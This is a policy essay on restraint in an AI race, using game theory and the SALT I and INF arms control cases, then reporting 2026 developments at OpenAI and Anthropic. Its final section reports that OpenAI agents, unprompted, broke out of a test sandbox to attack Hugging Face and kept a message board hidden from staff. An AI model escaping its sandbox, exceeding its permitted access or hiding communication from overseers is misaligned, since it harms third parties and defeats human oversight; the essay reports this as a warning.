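# Restraint in an AI race while a rival keeps building: how to limit the rival instead of matching it

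## Matching a rival or limiting it: the choice and its terms

A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, known as the frontier. Staying near it takes large amounts of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI. Several of these companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive work at least as well as people, and then superintelligence, which would far outdo them. Many people in the field fear that such a system could escape human control. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 per cent put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 per cent or more.

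That fear gives a developer a reason for restraint, which means deliberately developing AI more slowly, or less far, than it could. Pacing is a mild form of restraint that means running frontier research below its maximum speed without stopping it. But the rival has not agreed to slow down, and if the developer in front (the leader) slows while the one behind (the follower) keeps going, the lead shrinks. The lead is the number of months since the leader first had the capability that the follower has now. A leader eight months ahead can use some of those months for caution and still be in front, but a developer level with its rival has no such margin.

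"Developer" can mean a company or a state. Companies train the models, and Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) write in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that frontier laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design regulations. A state governs several such companies at once and can push them or hold them back. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) note in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, that states, firms and researchers run overlapping races with different incentives. So a company that slows down has rivals at home as well as abroad, and few tools against either. It can guard its own models, refuse service to customers who copy them, and promise to hold back if others do, but it cannot stop a shipment of chips, sign a treaty or threaten force. To limit a foreign rival, it mostly has to persuade its own government to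 act, and that government may not want to slow down either.

### Building up or holding down

A developer whose rival keeps building can match the rival or limit it. Matching means answering the rival's build-up with one's own to keep one's relative position, and two sides that both do this are in a balancing competition. Limiting means holding down the rival's capabilities by agreement, denial or threat, and in a limiting competition each side tries to do this to the other. These are working labels, not standard arms control terms, though both kinds of conduct are familiar in that field. A national arms policy can aim at the greatest possible superiority, deterrence, arms control, staged disarmament by everyone, or disarming alone. Matching belongs with the first two. Slowing down and doing nothing about the rival is the AI equivalent of disarming alone.

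Limiting a rival is often no gentler than matching it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) distinguishes three purposes, each based on a theory of why wars start. People who blame arms industries and the militarist culture around them want disarmament. People who blame weapons that reward striking first want stability, which means restricting those weapons and allowing defensive ones. People who blame particular states want advantage, which means keeping the dangerous state weaker than the peaceful one. A treaty can do that through stricter limits on the adversary, as when the United States and Britain held Japan to a ten-to-six ratio in naval strength between the world wars, or through equal limits on a technology that favours the adversary.

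For a developer that wants to slow down, stability and advantage call for different limits. A limit meant for stability slows both sides, while one meant for advantage slows only the rival. The second kind gives whoever imposes it room to slow down but leaves them free to continue at full speed.

States also combine the two responses. An essay in War on the Rocks, a security-policy magazine, describes American leaders in the Cold War racing in technologies where the United States was strong while using treaties to limit areas of Soviet strength. Cameron (2025) reports that recent scholars read the SALT negotiations of the 1970s in much the same way. Maurer later turned this approach into advice. NPEC's *Making Arms Control Competitive Again* summarises the first rule of his "competitive arms control" as avoiding limits on military technologies in which one has a decisive advantage. Applied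 to AI, that rule tells a leading country not to limit frontier development, which is what a leader inclined to restraint would want to limit.

Matching does not have to go on forever. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, models two states that choose in each period whether to add a unit of arms and whether to attack. Arms accumulate, and an attacker wins if it has at least *m* times as many as the defender. If the states are patient and value conquest enough, both build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other stood still, and then they stop. With *m* = 3 they stop after one unit each, since one more would give either state only two against one. With *m* = 2 they stop after two units each. As *m* falls towards 1, the number of units they build before stopping grows without limit. Anyone who expects a small lead in AI to bring total dominance is in effect claiming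 that *m* is close to 1, in which case the states would stop only after building a great many units.

Some people defend matching as a route to restraint. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead and then "cash in" part of it for safety work when the danger is greatest. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that the plan works only if the government wants to use its lead for safety and China does not respond while the lead grows.

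China might well react, for a reason that scholars of international relations call the security dilemma. When one state arms to protect itself, its neighbour cannot tell whether it is preparing to attack, so the neighbour arms too and both end up less secure. The dilemma is worst where offensive and defensive capabilities look alike, and AI is a bad case because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI capability the way one counts planes or missiles. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, want the United States to calm such fears by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other nations. They call this restraint, but they mean restraint in using AI, which a state could practise while developing AI at full speed.

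### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Suppose the rival agreed to slow down and kept its word. If the developer would still want to race, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both advance and end up worse off than if both had held back. If the developer would rather hold back too, they are in a trust dilemma (also known as a stag hunt), in which each prefers mutual restraint but fears being the only one to hold back.

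The RAND study shows how one situation turns into the other. Two states each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI receives *A* and the second receives *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which stands for catastrophe. A state that keeps the normal pace while its rival accelerates arrives first with probability *x*, which is below one half. Take *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, purely as an illustration. One state's expected payoffs are then:

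| Pace of the two states | Payoff if *c* = 1 | Payoff if *c* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the normal pace | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates, its rival does not | 7 | 4 |
| Its rival accelerates, it does not | 3 | 0 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 2 |

When *c* is 1, accelerating is better against both a slow rival (7 against 6) and a fast one (5 against 3), so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is 4, staying slow is better against a slow rival (6 against 4), but accelerating is still better against a fast one (2 against 0). Staying slow becomes the better response to a slow rival when *c* exceeds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), the expected gain from jumping ahead, which is 2 here.

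In a prisoner's dilemma, reassuring the rival is useless, because it will accelerate even if it is certain that you will hold back. A restrained developer has to change the rival's payoffs, by reducing what it gains by winning or increasing the penalties for racing. In a trust dilemma, imperfect evidence that the other side will hold back can be enough. With the payoffs above, holding back has the higher expected payoff once the chance that the rival does the same exceeds 2 divided by *c*, which is 50 per cent when *c* is 4 and 20 per cent when *c* is 10. Matching the rival in a trust dilemma is self-defeating, because it destroys the rival's reason to trust.

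States can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma if they choose again every round, because each can threaten to accelerate permanently the first time the other accelerates. In the RAND model, this works if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and if, until it arrives, both states do better under mutual restraint than under mutual racing. Each state must also be able to see what the other is doing.

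In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They start from the racers' own premise, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. But rivals would then have cause to attack the project before it finished. Losing control of a system stronger than any army would be ruinous, and the rapid progress that such an advantage requires also makes control hardest. Even a controlled system would give a handful of people overwhelming power inside their own country. A state that weighs these risks prefers that nobody build superintelligence.

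The argument holds only for people who accept its premise, and its conclusion does not rule out a race. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which the United States builds because it sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control if it does, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build if the United States does not.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI (2026)*, by contrast, models the race as a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a state's security as the state's own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so pausing alone always reduces security. The measure omits any catastrophe that hits both sides equally, which guarantees this result. The disagreement is over how heavily governments weigh such a catastrophe. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates how likely catastrophe must be to make the race a trust dilemma. A 10 per cent chance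 is enough if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent is enough if it is 99 times as bad.

Officials do not always appear to have made that calculation. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote the remark with alarm in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that Beijing favours international AI arms control because it intends to cheat. If they are right, China's payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma and American reassurance would be wasted. But Beijing's support for arms control does not by itself show an intention to cheat, since a government that sincerely wanted mutual limits would also ask for it.

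All of this treats the two sides as equals. Roussel and colleagues let one of them lead, and find a situation they call Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the follower races. In their model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a state that pauses can still develop the technology, but more slowly. Suppose the winner gains everything, the leader would win nine times in ten at equal pace, and there is little uncertainty about the technology. Their formulas then make pausing the leader's best choice, whatever the follower does, once catastrophe is about as bad as a safe win is good. The follower keeps racing until catastrophe is about 3.7 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the leader would win 99 times in 100, it can pause however mild a catastrophe would be, while the follower keeps racing until catastrophe is about 4.1 times as bad. In this model, then, a wider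 gap makes the leader more willing to pause, but not the follower.

The 15 per cent is an assumption drawn from surveys. Roussel and colleagues differ more deeply from RAND on what one side's restraint achieves. In RAND's model, if one state accelerates, both suffer the full harm, so the other's caution makes nobody safer. Roussel and colleagues make the danger depend on how careful the winner was, so a leader that is likely to win makes everyone safer by pausing. Their result assumes that the race ends when somebody wins. If the loser can still build a superintelligence carelessly, the leader's caution adds much less safety.

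### Four ways to limit a rival

A state can limit a rival by denying it inputs, above all advanced chips. It can also slow diffusion, the spread of a leader's progress to followers through publications, staff moves, theft and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Companies can do part of this work themselves. A state can threaten a response, such as sabotage, if the rival goes too far. Or it can agree with the rival on mutual limits, with verification that lets each party confirm the other is complying.

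Denial and slower copying limit what the rival can do, so they do not depend on its goodwill. A threat changes the rival's payoffs, which suits a prisoner's dilemma, but it also worsens the security dilemma. Agreement suits a trust dilemma and is the only one of the four designed to slow both sides, but it also has the most doubters. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) includes the view that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI. One reason, according to another essay in War on the Rocks, is that some nuclear agreements rested on parity and mutual vulnerability, and a race that might end in a lasting monopoly may offer neither.

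A country could also avoid choosing between matching its rival and limiting it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to concentrate on resilience and on countering whatever AI-enabled forces an adversary fields, rather than trying to win the race or restrict its pace. This protects a country against its rival's AI but does little for a developer worried about AI that nobody controls.

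### Whether there is a race

Some scholars reject the word "race" altogether. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research (2025)* finds broad agreement that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, although there may be an arms race in military AI. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. As evidence to the contrary, Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than 53 billion dollars.

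Arbel and Tokson object that the competition has no finish line, and that talk of a race can start one by worsening the security dilemma. Their best point is that AI knowledge spreads to rivals. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. By moving faster, the leader can therefore help its rival advance.

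Leads do last in some fields, such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, where they rest on factories and tacit skill. Arbel and Tokson admit one possible exception within AI, a system that improves itself quickly enough to compound its advantage, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to limit it. Rendall and colleagues are less sure, because AI coding agents already do a crucial part of AI engineering.

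If Arbel and Tokson are right about leaks, a leader that slows down also slows the follower somewhat, so restraint is itself a way to limit the rival. The follower's own progress still continues and determines the catch-up time, the number of months the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped today.

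## Two Cold War cases: SALT I and the INF Treaty

By the end of the 1960s the United States had stopped adding nuclear missile launchers, while the Soviet Union was still building them. The American force had stayed at 1,054 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and 656 on submarines since 1967. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, which reprints a State Department history, puts Soviet land-based launchers at around 1,000 when the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969 and around 1,500 when the first round ended in May 1972, an increase of about 200 a year.

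President Richard Nixon would have liked to restore American superiority. But as Kieninger (2016) explains in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, the Vietnam War and other commitments had used up the money for a larger arms race, so he tried to cap the Soviet force instead of matching it.

His predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, had also tried. In 1964 Johnson proposed a freeze, which the Soviets rejected because they were behind and it would have kept them there. When he raised the subject again at a 1967 summit, the Soviet premier stonewalled. Kieninger thinks the Kremlin would not bargain until it had reached parity. If those behind in AI reason the same way, they will become interested in a freeze at about the time they catch up, when the leader can no longer slow down for safety without falling behind.

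### Missile defence as a bargaining chip

A bargaining chip is a programme that one side offers to cut in return for a concession. Nixon's was Safeguard, a plan to shoot down incoming warheads with interceptor missiles at up to twelve sites. The Soviet Union had a limited system around Moscow. Such defences worried both sides because a country that can limit the damage from retaliation has less to fear from starting a war, and because the obvious response to a defence is to build more missiles.

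Moscow wanted a treaty on defences alone, which would have stopped Safeguard and left the Soviet missile programme free to continue. Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, refused to sign one without a freeze on offensive missiles. Garrity and Mahan, in *Nixon and Arms Control*, use Nixon's secret White House recordings to trace the bargaining. In January 1971 Kissinger proposed the linked deal to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, through a private channel that even the secretary of state did not know about. The Politburo agreed in principle in February, and the two governments announced the framework on 20 May. Within days Soviet negotiators in Vienna were again trying to settle defences first. In response, Kissinger had the American ambassador drag out separate talks on the status of Berlin, which Moscow wanted to conclude.

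Safeguard was a weaker bargaining chip than it looked, because Congress might have cancelled it. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on its first phase, and the vice-president broke the tie. Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, concluded that Congress would not soon pay for twelve sites. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, his department then backed a strict limit, to limit the Soviets to two sites, the number Congress had authorised for the United States. In April 1970 the United States proposed one or two sites each, and the Soviets accepted at once, before conceding anything on missiles. When the Pentagon later thought Congress might fund four sites after all, it demanded a four-to-one advantage. The Soviets insisted on equal numbers, and the United States agreed.

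In January 1970 the State Department thought that delaying Safeguard's second phase would do little harm to the talks as long as work on the first continued. But if Congress rejected the second phase outright, the Soviet incentive to limit defences might shrink almost to nothing. An AI developer that hopes to trade its own restraint for a rival's faces much the same choice. It can slow its work and still have something to offer, but it loses that bargaining power if it announces a full stop in advance and without conditions.

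Arms races do not always produce bargaining of this kind. *To Arms Control or Not (2010)* compares the superpowers with Britain and France, which competed in warships during the nineteenth century without any arms diplomacy. It attributes the difference less to how well each side could count the other's forces than to whether the competition was tied to the rest of their relationship. Nixon and Kissinger linked SALT to Berlin, a summit and their opening to China. Two cases cannot prove much, but these suggest that a rival may accept limits for reasons that have little to do with the weapon.

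### What the 1972 accords allowed

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972, known together as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted missile defences indefinitely, and the Interim Agreement froze offensive launchers for five years.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
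| Submarine launchers, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers, ceiling | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, ceiling | 44 | 62 |
| Missile-defence sites | 2 (1 after 1974) | 2 (1 after 1974) |

Either side could go above its starting level at sea only by scrapping an equal number of older launchers. Each defence site could hold 100 interceptor launchers, according to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*. The figure of 1,618 is an American estimate that includes silos still under construction (Kieninger gives 1,607). The agreement, reproduced in Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (2021), contains no number for land-based launchers and only forbids either side to start building new fixed ones after 1 July 1972.

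The Soviet Union therefore kept a lead of more than 500 land-based launchers, and many Americans thought Nixon had surrendered. *Special SALT BriefNotes May 1972 (1972)*, a set of notes for defending the accords, answers that the United States had no plans for more land-based launchers anyway, so the only issue was whether the Soviet lead would grow. At 200 a year, the Soviets would have added another 1,000 in five years. But the notes also say that the Soviets perhaps did not intend to build more. If so, Nixon got less in exchange for limits on Safeguard than that figure implies, though he also gave up less, since Congress was unlikely to fund the whole system.

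Neither accord stopped research. The ABM Treaty banned testing and deploying new kinds of missile defence but allowed laboratory work on them, and each accord let a party withdraw on six months' notice if its "supreme interests" were in danger. Six months is little time to build a missile force, but an AI leader eight months ahead could lose most of its lead in that time.

### What satellites could check

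Each side checked the other by satellite, so neither had to admit inspectors. The agreements call this "national technical means" of verification, and they bar each side from interfering with the other's satellites or deliberately hiding things from them. The method worked because missile silos are large, fixed in place and slow to build.

Satellites were much worse at showing what a structure was for. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* discusses new Soviet silos that critics considered a breach of the freeze. Moscow said they housed launch controls, and Washington eventually accepted that. Later a satellite photographed a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government called it a space-tracking station for years before admitting the breach in 1989.

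SALT I's negotiators left out most of what satellites could not verify. The United States wanted a ban on mobile land-based missiles, which are hard to count, but the Soviets refused, and the Americans settled for declaring that deploying them would be inconsistent with the agreement's aims. The two sides also failed to define a "heavy" missile. The Americans again issued a nonbinding unilateral statement, and the Soviet Union later replaced many of its light missiles with a considerably larger type.

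### The permitted channels

The largest omission from SALT I was the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV), which lets one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. The United States began testing MIRVs in August 1968. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation at SALT, wanted both sides to stop testing them. He warned in 1969 that leaving some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

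Each side could probably have verified a ban on MIRV tests, since satellites or radar could observe the flights. But once MIRVs were in service, nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a missile carried, and the Soviets would not accept inspectors. Kieninger therefore argues that the two governments had to agree on a ban before either had tested enough to have a working weapon. Kissinger advised Nixon that a moratorium would limit his options, and the tests continued.

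Nixon and Kissinger were protecting an American advantage. In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy reassured Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that the permitted American missiles carried about 5,900 warheads against 3,700 on the Soviet side. Two years later the Soviet Union began to deploy its own MIRVs, on missiles that were bigger and could carry more, and it was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. MIRVs also made a crisis more dangerous, because a few accurate missiles could destroy many in their silos, giving an advantage to whichever side fired first.

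Both governments then tried to limit what they had left open. The second SALT treaty, signed in 1979, capped each side at 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, with no more than 1,320 missiles carrying MIRVs, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States did not ratify the treaty. Both sides still said they would comply, but the United States dropped that commitment in 1986.

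The Interim Agreement held launcher numbers roughly where they were but did not limit warheads. Anyone who wants to cap an AI rival has at least as much reason to worry about a gap like this as about cheating.

### The INF Treaty: threatening to match

In the later 1970s the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe but not the United States. NATO replied on 12 December 1979 with the dual-track decision. It would station 572 American missiles in Western Europe from 1983, 108 of them Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles. In the meantime the United States would negotiate with the Soviets, and if they accepted limits, NATO would deploy fewer missiles or none.

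*To Arms Control or Not* describes the general strategy, in which a state promises to answer a rival's deployment with its own, or to hold back only if the rival does. Unlike Nixon with Safeguard, NATO threatened to match the weapons it wanted to limit.

In November 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel all 572 missiles if the Soviets scrapped their SS-20s and two older types. The Soviets refused. Huge protests in Western Europe gave them some reason to hope that NATO would drop the plan without a Soviet concession, much as Congress might have dropped Safeguard. The first American missiles arrived in November 1983, and the Soviet negotiators walked out. Talks resumed in 1985. On 8 December 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all of both countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

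By the deadline in June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Both had to reach zero, so the side with more missiles had more to destroy. More than half of the Soviet total were shorter-range missiles that had not been at issue in 1979, and only 654 were SS-20s. The American total exceeds 572 because the treaty also covered missiles in storage and an older Pershing model.

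Inspectors did what satellites could not by going to the bases to confirm the declared numbers and watching the missiles being destroyed. For thirteen years they could return at short notice. Each country also stationed inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants. A total ban made their work easier because even one forbidden missile found anywhere after the deadline was a violation.

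NATO's threat to match the Soviet missiles produced no limit for four years. The limit came only after NATO had started to deploy its own missiles and the Soviet Union had a new leader. Payne (2021), in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, introduces a symposium whose speakers give much of the credit to the American build-up. Others think that Gorbachev, who was politically weak at home, needed an agreement. Both explanations can be true. Without the deployment, Gorbachev would have had nothing to trade the SS-20s for, but earlier Soviet leaders had faced the same missiles and refused to make a deal.

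The dual-track method does not fit AI well. NATO could station missiles in Europe for four years and then destroy them without having done anything irreversible. A developer that fears frontier AI itself would have to threaten to build it, and then do so if the rival refused to accept limits. Under the RAND model's assumption that one side's acceleration endangers both, carrying out the threat harms the party that made it. The threat makes more sense for a state that mainly fears being second.

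### Does restraint bring restraint?

According to the "action-reaction" account of arms races, each side builds because the other does, so one side can slow the race by slowing itself. Kissinger used a version of this account to defend the ABM Treaty, telling Congress in a briefing on 15 June 1972 that a limit on defences "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems" (quoted by the National Security Archive).

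Payne calls the account, as critics of American weapons programmes use it, "generally bogus", and substantial evidence supports him. Soviet offensive forces grew most after the ABM Treaty, the opposite of what its supporters had promised. Nikolai Detinov, a Soviet general involved in arms control, said that the treaty had freed resources for the next generation of missiles with MIRVs. Andrew Marshall, a strategist who studied the record for RAND in 1972, found no "clear-cut, well-documented rapid action-reaction cycle". Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, told Congress in 1979, "When we build, they build; when we cut, they build."

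The years from 1967 to 1972 are even stronger evidence for the critics. The United States added no launchers while the Soviet Union added hundreds. The Soviets could not have been reacting to new American launchers, although they may well have been reacting to the existing American lead.

After 1972 the evidence is weaker, because the United States was not holding back. It had stopped adding launchers but was putting more warheads on the ones it had. According to the briefing notes of May 1972, MIRVs were expected to raise the number of warheads on American Minuteman missiles from about 1,100 to about 2,100. A Soviet planner would not have seen restraint in those figures. Kieninger also describes a clear case of the United States reacting to the Soviet Union, in which Soviet defences around Moscow became a major justification for the American MIRV programme. And if Detinov was right, Soviet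 planners did respond to the treaty, by spending the money it saved them in one area on another.

The critics' case also has weaknesses. They point out that when George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty in 2002, Russia signed a treaty with deep cuts instead of racing. But Michaela Dodge, one of the speakers, attributes Russia's reductions in the 1990s to a lack of money, which may explain 2002 as well. The speakers also accept that the two arsenals influenced each other, but they reject the claim that the United States drove the race and could end it by stopping.

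They are probably right about that, and it counts against a developer that slows down and simply hopes to be copied, but much less against negotiated limits. The Soviets kept to one missile-defence site for as long as the ABM Treaty lasted, and they destroyed every missile that the INF Treaty required them to destroy. In both cases the United States was bound by the same rule and could have answered a breach in kind.

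### Which conditions hold for AI

Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than a century of attempts to limit weapons and found that success depends on desirability and feasibility. Desirability is how horrible or destabilising a weapon seems compared with its military value. Feasibility requires that states can define clearly what they are limiting, comply, and check that others comply, and it is greater when an agreement needs fewer states. Reciprocity, the fear that a rival will answer a violation in kind, underlies both. They quote a study of 48 wars between states which concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare".

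How much the two superpowers wanted a weapon explains much of what they chose to limit. Missile defences looked destabilising and expensive, and Congress doubted their value. By 1987 each side had plenty of longer-range weapons that could hit the targets of the missiles it was giving up. MIRVs were as destabilising as any weapon under discussion, but in 1969 they were also the main American advantage, and Washington kept them. Frontier AI looks more like MIRVs. The leading country regards it as a decisive strength and has to weigh that against the fear that it might escape control. The one large difference is that AI, unlike a MIRV, could threaten the country that owns it.

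The Cold War agreements were relatively feasible because only two governments had to agree, they owned the weapons, and they could count launchers. But having only two parties eventually hurt the INF Treaty. China was never bound by it and built many missiles in the banned range. The United States complained about this when it withdrew in 2019, although its main complaint was that Russia had deployed a banned cruise missile.

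AI is harder to limit than missiles were. It has countless civilian uses, companies build it, and its definition is vague. Lamberth and Scharre, who write about military AI, add that software is invisible from outside. A weapon running a forbidden program can look exactly like one that is not, and a state could update the software as soon as inspectors leave.

The two cases suggest limiting something visible instead of the software, as the INF Treaty did when it banned whole classes of missile, whatever warheads they carried. For advanced AI, the best candidate is compute. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips, which are physical objects that only a few firms can make. Even imperfect controls could work, because a cheater would need a great many chips. Whether anyone can build reliable checks on chips and data centres is a separate technical question.

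But a limit on chips has the same weakness as the limit on launchers. Better algorithms get more capability out of each chip, just as MIRVs put more warheads on each launcher. Lamberth and Scharre cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy in recognising images halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. After three years at that rate, an unchanged cap would allow systems that would have needed sixteen times as much compute when it was set. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap, and the Interim Agreement alone took two and a half years to negotiate.

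They also argue that control is most effective during training, because running a finished model takes far less compute and anyone can copy a leaked model. Reasoning models, which appeared after they wrote, use much more compute when they run, so it may now be possible to control that stage too. Training still resembles the MIRV flight tests in that it is the stage outsiders have the best chance of observing. The United States could have proposed a ban on those tests in 1969 but did not, because it was ahead.

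## What US developers proposed and did in 2026

In 2026 American developers asked for limits on a technology in which they were ahead. Washington had refused to do the same in 1969, when it led in MIRVs. The two leading companies, OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), had competed for years, but two developments that summer changed attitudes.

One was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. When models do much of the research, each generation helps build the next, which is called recursive self-improvement. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the gain to AI itself, according to an Associated Press story published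 by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

The other was an attack by OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. In July OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with their usual safeguards reduced. Without being told to, the agents exploited a flaw in the software, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR found that roughly 700 agents took part over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*. Earlier accounts had suggested one or two. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents had been leaving each other notes for months on a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know about.

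The attack did little damage. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with equally bad aims might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is a guess about future capabilities, and Amodei does not present it as a forecast.

### A letter and an essay

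Staff at the laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July, before their chief executives wrote any plan. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. The signatories left open when the tools should be used. According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, 1,224 employees had signed within a day or so, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the text.

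*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) described the industry as believing that a slowdown might soon be needed but that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. This is strictly a trust dilemma, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would want only the others to slow down. The letter is some evidence that people inside the American laboratories would accept a slowdown that applied to them too, but it is not evidence about the Chinese laboratories.

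Amodei's essay followed in September. He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe, with outsiders confirming that they have done so, while training and technical progress continue. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because models then were too weak to show how a dangerous one might behave. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can now study such behavior.

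Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly the access of an employee. They would check safety practices, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Anthropic committed to this step at once, without waiting for anyone else. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

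*Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express describes four levels of ambition for that last step, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei models on SALT. As the newspaper objects, satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. SALT's negotiators would probably have left out a limit they couldn't verify.

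Democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over a rival that is not slowing down. If they slow by more, the rival will take the lead, and the democracies' precautions will no longer cover the most capable systems. Amodei therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible, and combines the slowdown with chip controls, a crackdown on distillation and tighter security.

In his September essay, Amodei hopes for an extra year or two for safety work. In November, WPXI reports, he put the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months. That lead would cover a one-year delay at best, and might cover only a quarter of a two-year delay. Either the lead has to grow or China has to slow down too. Anthropic has argued separately that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, the same length as the delay Amodei hopes for,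 by acting against chip smuggling and distillation.

The New Indian Express argues that Amodei's essay contradicts itself by asking America to slow down and pull further ahead at once. It compares the essay to Subversion, the situation in Roussel and colleagues' model in which the leader pauses and the follower races. In that situation, it notes, the follower stops racing only when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, whatever happens to its chip supply. That is right about the follower, and the essay gives Beijing little new reason to be afraid. But in the same model, the leader becomes more willing to pause as the gap widens. Limiting China's chip supply can therefore make room for American restraint without producing any Chinese restraint. The drawback is that a limit meant to give the leader room for caution looks the same to Beijing as one meant to keep China down.

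### What the companies did

OpenAI had paused some of its work before Amodei wrote. On 18 August it announced that it had halted parts of its training for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, remained on hold after that. Smaller runs, other research and product work continued. OpenAI also said that new monitoring and isolation would add about 20 per cent, on average, to the computing cost of some training.

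Forlini reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development for safety. Its Preparedness Framework committed it to pausing if a model reached a "critical" level of risk, and it could not rule out that its new model, Astra, had reached that level in cybersecurity. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its safeguards made such a pause unnecessary. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) observed that neither company was stopping.

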